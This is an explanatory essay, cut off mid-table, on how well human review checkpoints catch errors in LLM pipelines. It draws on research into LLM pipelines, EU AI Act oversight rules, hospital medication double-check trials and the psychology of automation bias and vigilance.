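# Do human validation checkpoints catch errors in multi-step LLM pipelines?

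## What is a validation checkpoint, and what does it mean for one to work?

A validation checkpoint is a point in an automated process where work stops until a person reviews it and accepts, changes or rejects it. Developers add checkpoints to systems that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, because these models' mistakes read as fluently as their correct work. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include any pause in a running application to get human permission, clarification or other input. The narrower definition is more useful for studying whether checkpoints catch errors, because a person who only answers a question for the software hasn't checked its work.

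Most of these systems are pipelines, which split a task into a sequence of steps. A language model does at least some of the steps, and each step works from what earlier steps produced, so later steps build on any early mistake. A person at a checkpoint is supposed to catch the mistake before later steps use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight."

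### An evidence review in five steps

Medical researchers already run evidence reviews as pipelines. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, such as whether keyhole gallbladder surgery is safer than open surgery, and a meta-analysis pools their results into one estimate. In simplified form, the work has five steps: frame the question, find the studies, extract the numbers from each study, analyse them, and write up the result.

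*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes an open-source system that takes Claude through the whole sequence in ten finer stages. A person must make the decision at five points: the question and eligibility criteria, disagreements over which studies to include, the type of analysis, the quality of the evidence, and what the result means for patients. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) describes a similar pipeline that completes a review for $19 to $29 in model fees.

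The LUMEN tests also turned up an error of the kind checkpoints are meant to stop. In the gallbladder review, a cheaper comparison version that extracted the data in a single pass gave an odds ratio of 0.88 for one biliary outcome instead of the correct 2.15. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome under two treatments, and a value of 1 means no difference, so the error made a treatment that raised the odds appear to lower them. An automatic range check would miss this error because 0.88 is an ordinary odds ratio. Huang and Lin warn that errors of this kind pass silently into the pooled estimate. A silent error is one that triggers no failed test, warning or other visible sign.

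A person can check an action before the software takes it. In meta-pipe, the model drafts the database search, and an expert must review and refine the draft before the search runs. Coding agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out programming actions by itself, have used the same kind of check on much smaller steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default where the company's coding agent asked the user's permission before it ran a command or modified a file. (Anthropic changed that default on most of its plans in August 2026.) A checkpoint where an agent asks permission for one action is called an approval prompt.

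A person can also review an intermediate product, such as the table of extracted numbers before anyone pools them. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* divides a safety assessment into stages for collecting, extracting, appraising and integrating evidence, and an expert evaluates and approves the product of each stage.

Another checkpoint is sign-off on the finished output, where a reviewer reads the manuscript and decides whether to release it. The reviewer doesn't have to fix anything. In the social-science pipeline of *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a run can end at the publication gate with a documented refusal and no paper.

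### The arithmetic of a single check

Suppose each of the five steps adds an error in 4% of runs, independently of the others. The probability that all five steps are error-free is then 0.96^5, or 81.5%, so 18.5% of runs contain at least one error. The fraction of items reaching a checkpoint that contain an error is called the prevalence.

Now put one person at the end. The catch rate is the share of errors present at a checkpoint that the reviewer detects and stops (statisticians call it sensitivity). The residual error rate is the share of finished outputs that still contain an error after all checks. With a single check the two are related very simply:

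residual error rate = prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors leaves 7.4% of runs wrong, while one who catches 13.6% leaves 16.0% wrong, which is barely better than having no reviewer.

Both catch rates have some basis in measurement. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) reviewed résumés rewritten by a language model and removed 59% of their unsupported claims. The lower figure comes from an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts in a coding session, and the testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to those prompts, so it had an interest in a low number.

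A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. The table uses 1,000 runs of the evidence review, a 60% catch rate and an illustrative 5% false alarm rate.

| Out of 1,000 runs | Run contains an error | Run is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops it | 111 | 41 |
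| Reviewer passes it | 74 | 774 |

About a quarter of the runs that this reviewer stops contain no errors. If the pipeline improves until only 1% of runs contain an error, and the reviewer stays just as good, 1,000 runs yield 6 real catches and about 50 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten objections are mistaken. Because this change comes entirely from the lower error rate, a catch rate measured in one pipeline is a poor guide to how useful the reviewer's objections will be in another.

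For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all five steps are equally error-prone and fail independently, that the reviewer adds no errors, and that every run the reviewer stops is corrected and joins the finished outputs. (If the team discarded all 152 stopped runs instead, 74 of the 848 remaining outputs would be wrong, or 8.7%.) Lin and Yeh similarly calculate that ten stages with 95% accuracy each would give only about 60% accuracy from end to end. They think this substantially overstates the problem because human decision points correct some errors, many errors do not compound, and the statistical stages run on conventional code that introduces no language-model errors. Their reasoning seems right, but they have no validation data yet, and they leave open whether human oversight improves or degrades the pipeline's overall accuracy.

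The formula also assumes that the reviewer either fixes a run completely or misses it completely, which can mislead anyone who reads a published catch rate. This hardly matters when errors are rare. If the reviewer instead catches each error separately, with the same 60% chance, the residual error rate rises from 7.4% to 7.7%. But it matters a great deal when one output contains many errors. Takano's 60 rewritten résumés averaged 6.88 unsupported claims each before review and 2.82 after it, which is where the 59% comes from. Yet the share of résumés with at least one such claim fell only from 96.7% to 75.0%, and that share is the relevant measure for an employer who cares whether a given résumé is truthful. Both measures are imprecise because Takano was the only reviewer and another language model counted the claims, but a gap between them would arise in any pipeline that produces many errors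 per output.

### What has to happen for a catch

A checkpoint's catch rate measures how often four things all happen. The error has to be visible from the checkpoint, the reviewer has to notice it, the reviewer has to act on it, and the repair has to remove both the error and whatever later steps built on it. If each happens nine times in ten, given that the ones before it happened, the catch rate is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, and about a third of the errors get through.

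To catch an error, a reviewer must first be able to see evidence of it. Someone who reads the finished gallbladder review sees an odds ratio of 0.88 and a sensible paragraph interpreting it. The evidence that the number is wrong is in a trial report that the reader may never open. A study that the pipeline wrongly excluded is even harder to spot because it doesn't appear in the review. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how detection changes as errors move through a pipeline. They planted 346 wrong figures just after the first stage of a four-stage pipeline for financial analysis, and asked the language model GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims in the text at each stage, without the source documents. It detected 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. Errors change form as they spread, so a wrong dollar amount could become a growth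 rate and then a sentence about cost pressure. The study used only machine checkers, but a human reviewer with only the final text would also lack the source documents.

Takano's experiment shows that a reviewer can have the information needed to catch an error and still not notice it. Takano had a list of the candidate's true claims beside each résumé, so nearly every fabrication was detectable. Takano removed all six invented identities, but only 54.5% of the claims that had lost a qualifier (a "basic" skill listed without the word "basic", for example) and the same share of plausible new claims. Errors were more likely to be missed the more they resembled ordinary résumé prose.

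A reviewer who notices something odd may still let it pass, out of haste or deference, or because they lack the authority to stop the work. Direct evidence on this step is harder to find, because a reviewer who says nothing looks the same whether or not they saw the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap among AI agents. In 72% of 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The 88% figure mixes failures to notice with failures to act, and a language model did the annotation, but the result suggests that agents often fail to use evidence already in the record.

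Repair is the easiest condition to forget. If the reviewer corrects 0.88 to 2.15 in the extraction table but nobody reruns the analysis, the pooled estimate and the conclusion stay wrong. Singh and Pawar saw something like this when they placed automatic checks between the stages of their pipeline. In 87 of 266 interventions (32.7%), the check suppressed the wrong figure but the next agent failed to carry the correction forward, so the number was missing from the report. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a deviation 31% of the time, but no response removed the faulty state. Review can also introduce errors. One of Takano's résumés was clean before the review and contained an unsupported claim after it.

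Which condition is hardest to meet depends on the kind of checkpoint. At an approval prompt, repair takes almost no work, because a command that the user refuses never runs. Visibility is harder to achieve, because the user sees one command and perhaps little of the plan behind it. At final sign-off, the reviewer has the whole result but little of its history, and a proper repair may mean redoing most of the work. At a checkpoint between these two, a reviewer with the extraction table and the trial reports side by side can see the error before much depends on it, if they have time to compare them.

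### How much rests on human review

Developers of deployed agents rely heavily on people. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners from July to October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents to a question about autonomy, 68% reported that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Of the 31 respondents to a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge whether outputs were correct, 52% used a language model as judge, and 42% used fixed rules. In interviews with 20 teams, the researchers also heard of people serving as final verifiers, such as engineers who decide whether to carry out an agent's recommendations.

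These percentages are rough because the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, the subsamples are small, and agents have changed a good deal since 2025. The 74% also combines checking during development with checking in live use, so it is not the share of systems that have a checkpoint. Still, only a very large bias would overturn the general finding that many organisations rely on a person to find the model's errors. The survey figures don't measure how often that person succeeds.

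Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Of the four conditions, the article addresses visibility and the power to act.

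Article 14 also deals with noticing, though more weakly. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. But a person who knows about automation bias can still approve a wrong answer, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often that happens.

Remote biometric identification, which includes identifying people at a distance by their faces, has a stricter rule. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The reason, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match has significant consequences for the person concerned. EU or national law may exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers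 the two-person requirement disproportionate. The second person helps less if both tend to miss the same errors, and the word "separately" leaves unclear whether the second may know what the first decided.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

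Regulators therefore have some time to decide what counts as compliance, and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that there is a trained reviewer and a stop button, but regulators would need an experiment to find out whether the reviewer presses the button when the system is wrong.

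## What did hospitals find when they measured double checks?

Before a nurse gives certain drugs in hospital, a second nurse has to verify the patient, drug, dose and route (by mouth or by injection, for example). This double check is a validation checkpoint of the kind described above, because the first nurse can't give the drug until the second agrees. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Johanna Westbrook, who studies patient safety at Macquarie University in Sydney, traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. She points out that nobody tested it on wards before it spread. Westbrook wants hospitals to drop mandatory double checks and has led or co-written much of the research on them.

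People who say that double checks don't work may mean that requiring them doesn't reduce errors, that the checks nurses actually perform don't catch errors, or that even independent checks wouldn't. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal. Hospitals should stop double-checking if independent checks don't catch errors, but if they do and nurses rarely perform them, hospitals might instead keep the check for a few dangerous drugs and have nurses do it independently.

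### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a doctor prescribes 210 mg of paracetamol for a small child, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. The first nurse draws up 8.75 ml, holds out the syringe and asks a colleague, "8.75 of paracetamol, all right?" The colleague sees 8.75 on the syringe and agrees. This is a primed check, because the colleague was told the answer before checking it. In an independent check, the colleague would work out the volume from the prescription and the bottle without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then read the syringe. If the first nurse had divided wrongly, the independent check would probably expose the mistake, while the primed check would confirm only that the syringe held the volume the nurse had stated.

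Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, argue that hospitals use one name for several different mental tasks. They define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A double check makes the same comparison twice, even if one person makes it both times. Working out a dose is a calculation, which produces new information. They call it a plausibility review when a nurse uses their own knowledge to realise that a drug needs a different carrier fluid.

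Independence works well for calculations. For example, a second person can count pills and write down the number before looking at the first person's count. Comparisons are harder, because the checker has to read either the label or the prescription first, and that creates an expectation about the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest ways to weaken this expectation, such as reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left, but they think full independence is impossible here. They consider independence unimportant for plausibility reviews, and recommend doing these in a calm place without interruptions.

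They would therefore drop the term "primed check" and describe each procedure exactly. They have a point about labels, but the term still identifies checks in which the first nurse told the second what to expect, and an observer on a ward can record that.

People do all of these tasks when they review a language model's output. In the evidence review described earlier, checking the model's table against the trial report is a comparison, and asking whether the result makes medical sense is a plausibility review. Extracting an odds ratio from the report again from scratch counts as a calculation, and it is the only one of the three tasks that can be fully independent.

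### What observers saw in a Sydney children's hospital

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from a study Westbrook's team carried out in 2016 and published in 2021. Observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs. It explicitly barred nurses from telling each other the details beforehand and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the dose had been checked then compared it with the patient's chart to find errors.

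Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. Only 36 doses (1.0%) had an independent check. Another 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed check, and the remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. According to Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine*, errors occurred in 72 of every 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 of every 100 that were not.

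| | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check mandatory (3,563 doses) | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double check optional (1,577 doses) | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

These rates are so high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. Most of the errors were minor. The team also rated each error's potential harm, and mandatory double checks made no significant difference to that either.

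The study measured the errors that remained after the check, so one can only infer the catch rate by comparing checked doses with unchecked ones. That comparison is limited because nurses decided which checks to skip, only 231 doses went unchecked, and some errors may have happened after the second nurse had left. The team did adjust for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances.

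The interval is also compatible with a modest benefit. At its favourable end, double-checking would lower the share of doses with an error from about 71% to 61%, removing about one error in seven. These figures are hard to reconcile with a check that catches most errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or roughly 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

By contrast, errors were less common when nurses requested an optional check. They could decide whether to request one for lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and inhalers, and did so for 416 of 1,577 doses. Most of the difference came from wrong-dose errors, which occurred 17.3 times per 100 double-checked doses and 29.0 times per 100 others.

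Independence can't explain this, because only seven of those 416 checks were independent. Perhaps nurses asked for help when something was unclear, so the second nurse had a specific question to answer. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which fits that explanation. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who stops to ask may be more careful anyway. The study can't separate these explanations, although its result would be surprising if primed checks never caught anything.

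The Sydney data are evidence against the mandatory double-check policy and against routine primed checks. They don't show whether independent checks work, because only 43 of the 5,140 doses had one, which is far too few to tell.

### What a signature can hide

The Sydney hospital would have learned little about this from its own paperwork. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and warned that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent or attentive one. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, describes how primed checks arose to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign, and calls them "performative at best".

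In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation study in Lausanne, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of staff from a geriatric department to prepare morphine and give it to a mannequin. The department already required an independent double check for opioids. The researchers scored each pair on seven parts of that check: independent verification of the patient, drug, dose, route and time, use of the original prescription and drug, and speaking clearly aloud. The median pair did one of the seven. Nearly half the pairs (48%) checked the dose, but only 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% the route.

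The researchers had also planted four errors in the room. Of the 86 pairs, 60% noticed that the patient's wristband didn't match the record, and 63% noticed that the morphine had expired. The wrong strength or form of the drug in the cupboard and the patient's recorded opioid allergy were each noticed by 55%. Six pairs injected a drug that the doctor had prescribed to be taken by mouth.

This was a training exercise with no single-check group, so the detection figures cover everything a pair did and don't isolate what the double check added. Doctors made up 24 of the pairs, but the median among nurses and healthcare assistants was also one item. The seven-item score is also an imperfect measure of independence, since speaking aloud can prime a partner. Still, the participants had just heard the exercise's objectives and knew that two assessors were watching, so they probably checked more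 thoroughly than usual.

Nurses have a higher opinion of double checks. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 86% believed a second person's check could catch an individual's errors, but 28% agreed that it was often a superficial routine in everyday practice. Some nurses must have held both views, so surveying reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring the errors they catch.

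### Thirteen studies, three of them good

The rest of the ward evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies from a literature search up to October 2018 and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors. Six of the studies reported only how often nurses carried out the check, and the other seven compared double with single checks. None measured harm to patients. The reviewers rated three studies as good.

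One of the good studies, from a children's hospital, measured only whether nurses did the double checks. Observers watched 2,000 doses and found that nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Nurses were most likely to skip the task that, in Pfeiffer and colleagues' terms, can be checked with full independence.

Another good study followed 1,058 doses on adult wards in a Finnish hospital. The odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). This is the most encouraging result from real wards, but the checks were not randomly assigned, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear how the nurses double-checked. Koyama and colleagues list the study among those that described their checks as independent, but Westbrook's team later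 wrote that the study hadn't defined double-checking. The third good study, described next, was a simulation.

*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes the classic ward trial, by Kruse and colleagues in 1992. The trial didn't earn the top rating, but it did assign how each of three wards in an Australian geriatric unit checked medicines. One ward gave medicines with two nurses for 23 weeks and then with one, another did the reverse, and the third used two nurses throughout. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one.

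By the residual error formula, a second nurse who reduces errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses catches 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients. This assumes that the first nurse works just as carefully when a colleague will check. The trial also found that the second nurse added 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so preventing each error took about 20 hours. Kruse and colleagues were unsure whether the reduction mattered clinically.

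The trial's weak point is its error counts, which came from charts and incident reports. Kruse and colleagues found about 3 errors per 1,000 doses with a single nurse, while the Sydney observers found about 710. Different drugs, patients and definitions account for some of that gap, but Kruse and colleagues surely missed many errors, and the 29% applies only to the ones they found. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because staff knew about it.

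In a later American trial, five hospital units gave insulin with either a mandatory double check or the usual procedure. The researchers counted errors that nurses reported anonymously in the double-check group, but searched medical records for errors in the other group. Nurses are unlikely to report every error, so the double-check group would have looked better even if the check had done nothing. The apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many doses.

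Incident reports can also make double-checking look less effective than it is. Alsulami and colleagues describe a Glasgow children's hospital that collected 195 reports of medication errors over 65 months. In 130 of them the error had occurred despite a double check, and in 58 nobody had double-checked. These counts don't show whether double-checking failed, because that depends on how many doses staff double-checked. If they double-checked 90% of doses, the reported error rate would have been about four times higher without a check than with one. A team that counts how many of its pipeline's known failures passed human review will have the same problem unless it also knows how much correct and incorrect work the reviewers saw.

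### Two planted errors

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planting errors, so that they know exactly which errors there were to catch. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a drug to a simulated patient with either a single or a double check. Each scenario contained a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

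| Planted error | Caught with a single check (22 pairs) | Caught with a double check (21 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug in the vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

Double checking caught each error more often, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. Pfeiffer and colleagues explain convincingly that a nurse can catch the wrong vial by comparing its label with the prescription, but the wrong dose was in the prescription itself. Comparing the label with it would only confirm the dose, so a nurse had to know enough to doubt the order. People who review a model's output against its instructions face the same difficulty when the instructions are wrong.

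The trial was small, so its percentages are uncertain. The odds ratio for the wrong dose was 5.0, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 27.74, and the interval for the wrong vial ran from 1.0 to 408.5. The groups also gave different drugs. Double-checking pairs gave insulin, which hospital policy said needed two nurses, and single-checking pairs gave midazolam, a sedative that didn't. Nurses may be more careful with insulin, which would make double-checking look more effective than it is. But four of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

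Koyama and colleagues note that the pairs in the trial who checked independently found both errors more often than the pairs who didn't. But Douglass and colleagues hadn't assigned which pairs would check independently, and 21 pairs are too few to compare the two groups with any confidence.

### Would an independent check work?

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, objected to Koyama and colleagues' conclusions. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* (2019), it agreed that most of the studies were weak. But it argued that few had established that the checks were independent, and that more than half covered double checks of all kinds of medicine, which nurses lack the time to do properly. Weak studies of poorly performed checks can't show that properly performed checks are ineffective.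 ISMP also made the stronger claim that all seven comparative studies had found fewer errors with double checks.

The seven studies lean towards double checks overall, but three of them can't support either side. Koyama and colleagues report that in a study of 12 rural American hospitals, nine of ten errors reached patients when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 when they single-checked. This favours single checks, but the numbers are tiny. An Australian hospital recorded four errors in seven months under one system and five in seven months under the other. Koyama and colleagues assign the four to double-checking, but Alsulami and colleagues assign them to single-checking. At an American imaging service, staff intercepted four errors a month before the hospital enforced double checks and one a month after, which could mean that they made fewer errors or that they caught fewer.

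ISMP's main argument is sound, and the Sydney study, published after the reply, made it more relevant. Only 1% of the mandatory checks in that study were independent, so the hospital did not really test independent checks.

Westbrook's team has since run that test in a randomised simulation, published in March 2026. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines using both single checks and enforced independent double checks, with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%, which reduced the share of errors missed by about a third. Double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

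The gain came entirely from experienced nurses. Among nurses with at least five years of clinical experience, independent double checks caught 82.5% of errors and single checks caught 63.2%. Among newer nurses, the figures were 67.0% and 73.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses caught fewer errors than newer ones when working alone, so they had more room to improve. The split by experience is less certain than the overall result because there were only 41 simulations.

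Westbrook presents this trial as part of the case against double-checking. The 2026 article reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. It describes the results by experience without giving figures, and it omits the overall gain. Pairs caught more errors than single nurses did, so the 10% can't refer to what the two nurses caught between them. It presumably refers to how well one nurse performed when a colleague was also going to check. That would help explain why double checks disappoint, but a hospital deciding whether to use them needs to know how many errors get past both people.

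The trial is good evidence that an independent check can work. But more than a fifth of the planted errors still got past two nurses who had to check independently and knew they were in a study.

It is hard to get people to check independently on a normal shift. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on busy wards. The Sydney hospital had a detailed written policy, yet only one in a hundred doses that required a double check got an independent one. The EU AI Act requires two people to "separately" verify a biometric match, but this rule could easily go unfollowed too if regulators look only for two signatures.

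ISMP and Westbrook disagree less about policy than their titles suggest. ISMP recommends independent checks only for a very small selection of drugs, patients and tasks, and explicitly not for all children or all high-risk drugs. It also wants hospitals to consider barcode scanning and similar barriers first. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* reports that current policy requires two nurses to verify 70 to 90% of medicines for children in Australian hospitals. Neither ISMP's recommendations nor Westbrook's results support a rule that broad.

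*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024), by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, describes a 24-bed American unit that stopped requiring independent double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 37,968 doses, the researchers found no increase in reported medication errors, length of stay or deaths. This is reassuring about the policy change, but reported errors are a small and variable fraction of real ones, and a modest rise in drug errors might not noticeably affect length of stay or deaths, which depend on many other things. The unit's nurses may also have rarely checked independently under the old rule, in which case dropping it changed little.

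Larger tests of the policy are planned. Macquarie University has A$5 million for a national programme to move children's hospitals away from routine double-checking. In Britain, a programme described by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, or NIHR (2025), will design a safe way for one nurse to check medicines, then compare it with double-checking in a trial that assigns staff or patients by group. The trial should show whether hospitals can give up their current double check, but it can show what an independent check could achieve only if the double-checking nurses actually perform one.

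## Why do checkers miss errors that are in front of them?

Even in Westbrook's simulation, pairs of nurses with the prescription and the drug in front of them missed some of the planted errors. Psychologists have found several reasons for this. People defer to the person or machine that produced the answer, and they count on other checkers to find what they miss. Their attention also fades. They also adapt to how often errors turn up, so they miss a larger share when errors are rare.

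### Deference

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on deference to machines that used a simple flight simulator. The 80 students in it steered an aircraft while watching a map and gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid sometimes erred but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

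Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't, so following it was reasonable overall. But following it led to errors on the few events where the aid was wrong, and a reviewer at a checkpoint is useful only in those cases. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

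Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference, and neither did ordering students to verify every instruction or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, though students who had just learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

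Deference to people is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from interviews. Zhao and colleagues describe a study in a New Zealand children's hospital where junior nurses hesitated to ask seniors for a check because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. In an Australian hospital, graduate nurses were less likely to double-check when senior nurses skipped the step.

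One emergency department in Hong Kong assigns high-risk drugs to a senior checker, who is trained for the role, has at least five years' emergency experience and presumably has less reason to defer. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 of the department's nurses about the scheme in *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*. More than half said there were too few designated checkers at night. Three of the 15 checkers interviewed had less than five years' emergency experience, so the department may already have had to relax its own rule.

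People can defer to a language model because of how it writes, much as they defer to someone of higher rank. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### Relying on the other checker

When several people share a task, each may feel less responsible for it (diffusion of responsibility), which often leads them to put in less effort (social loafing). In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people cross-checked an automated system either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner checked less and found 25% fewer failures, so two people together did no better than one. The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, which suggests that they had been able to find the failures all along.

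In that experiment both people worked at the same time, but at a checkpoint one person usually reviews what another person or a model has finished. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this arrangement by having people look for a letter E in images made to resemble mammograms. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither group loafed.

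In another version, Cymek showed the second inspectors reliable, scripted marks that they believed came from a partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter of the session, the scripted partner marked nothing, although there were nine letters to find. The second inspectors found 3.05 of them on average and people working alone found 3.21, so any loafing did little harm here.

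Seeing a partner's decisions did more harm in an earlier pair of experiments, where participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Second inspectors who could see them checked substantially less and found fewer defects. Cymek suspects workload explains the difference, but the experiments differed in other ways too. If workload is the cause, reviewers who fit checkpoints around their other work are more at risk than the people in Cymek's quiet laboratory.

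How well people check also depends on their partner's record. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if that reader had been less reliable. People who check a model that is nearly always right are in the same position as second readers who followed a highly reliable first reader.

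### Fading attention

People tend to detect less the longer they keep watching for something, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Cymek's participants looked at 320 images, which took most of them 40 to 50 minutes. As the session went on, the people working alone and the first inspectors spent less time on each image, searched less of it and found fewer targets. Those working alone found 3.2 of nine targets in the last quarter, compared with an average of 3.6 in each of the earlier quarters.

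The drop is small, but the participants seem not to have noticed it. When asked whether they had put in less effort over time, they tended to disagree. A team that relies on its reviewers to say when they are tired may therefore find out too late. Mitchell and colleagues report "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, in which people stop paying close attention to the prompts they approve.

### Rare errors

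Rarity has a much larger effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the prevalence effect, and according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

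When errors are rare, reviewers might miss more of them because they get worse at telling errors from correct work, or because they become less willing to call something an error. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each item looks more or less wrong to the reviewer, who objects when that impression passes a certain threshold. Errors look more wrong on average, but some correct numbers look odd and some wrong ones look fine.

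If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe the reviewer completely:

- discrimination, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- threshold, c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell errors from correct items at all. When c is 0, the threshold lies midway between the two averages, and a higher c means that the reviewer needs more convincing before objecting. (Psychologists usually call d′ "sensitivity", a word that statisticians use for the catch rate.)

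| Reviewer | d′ | c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
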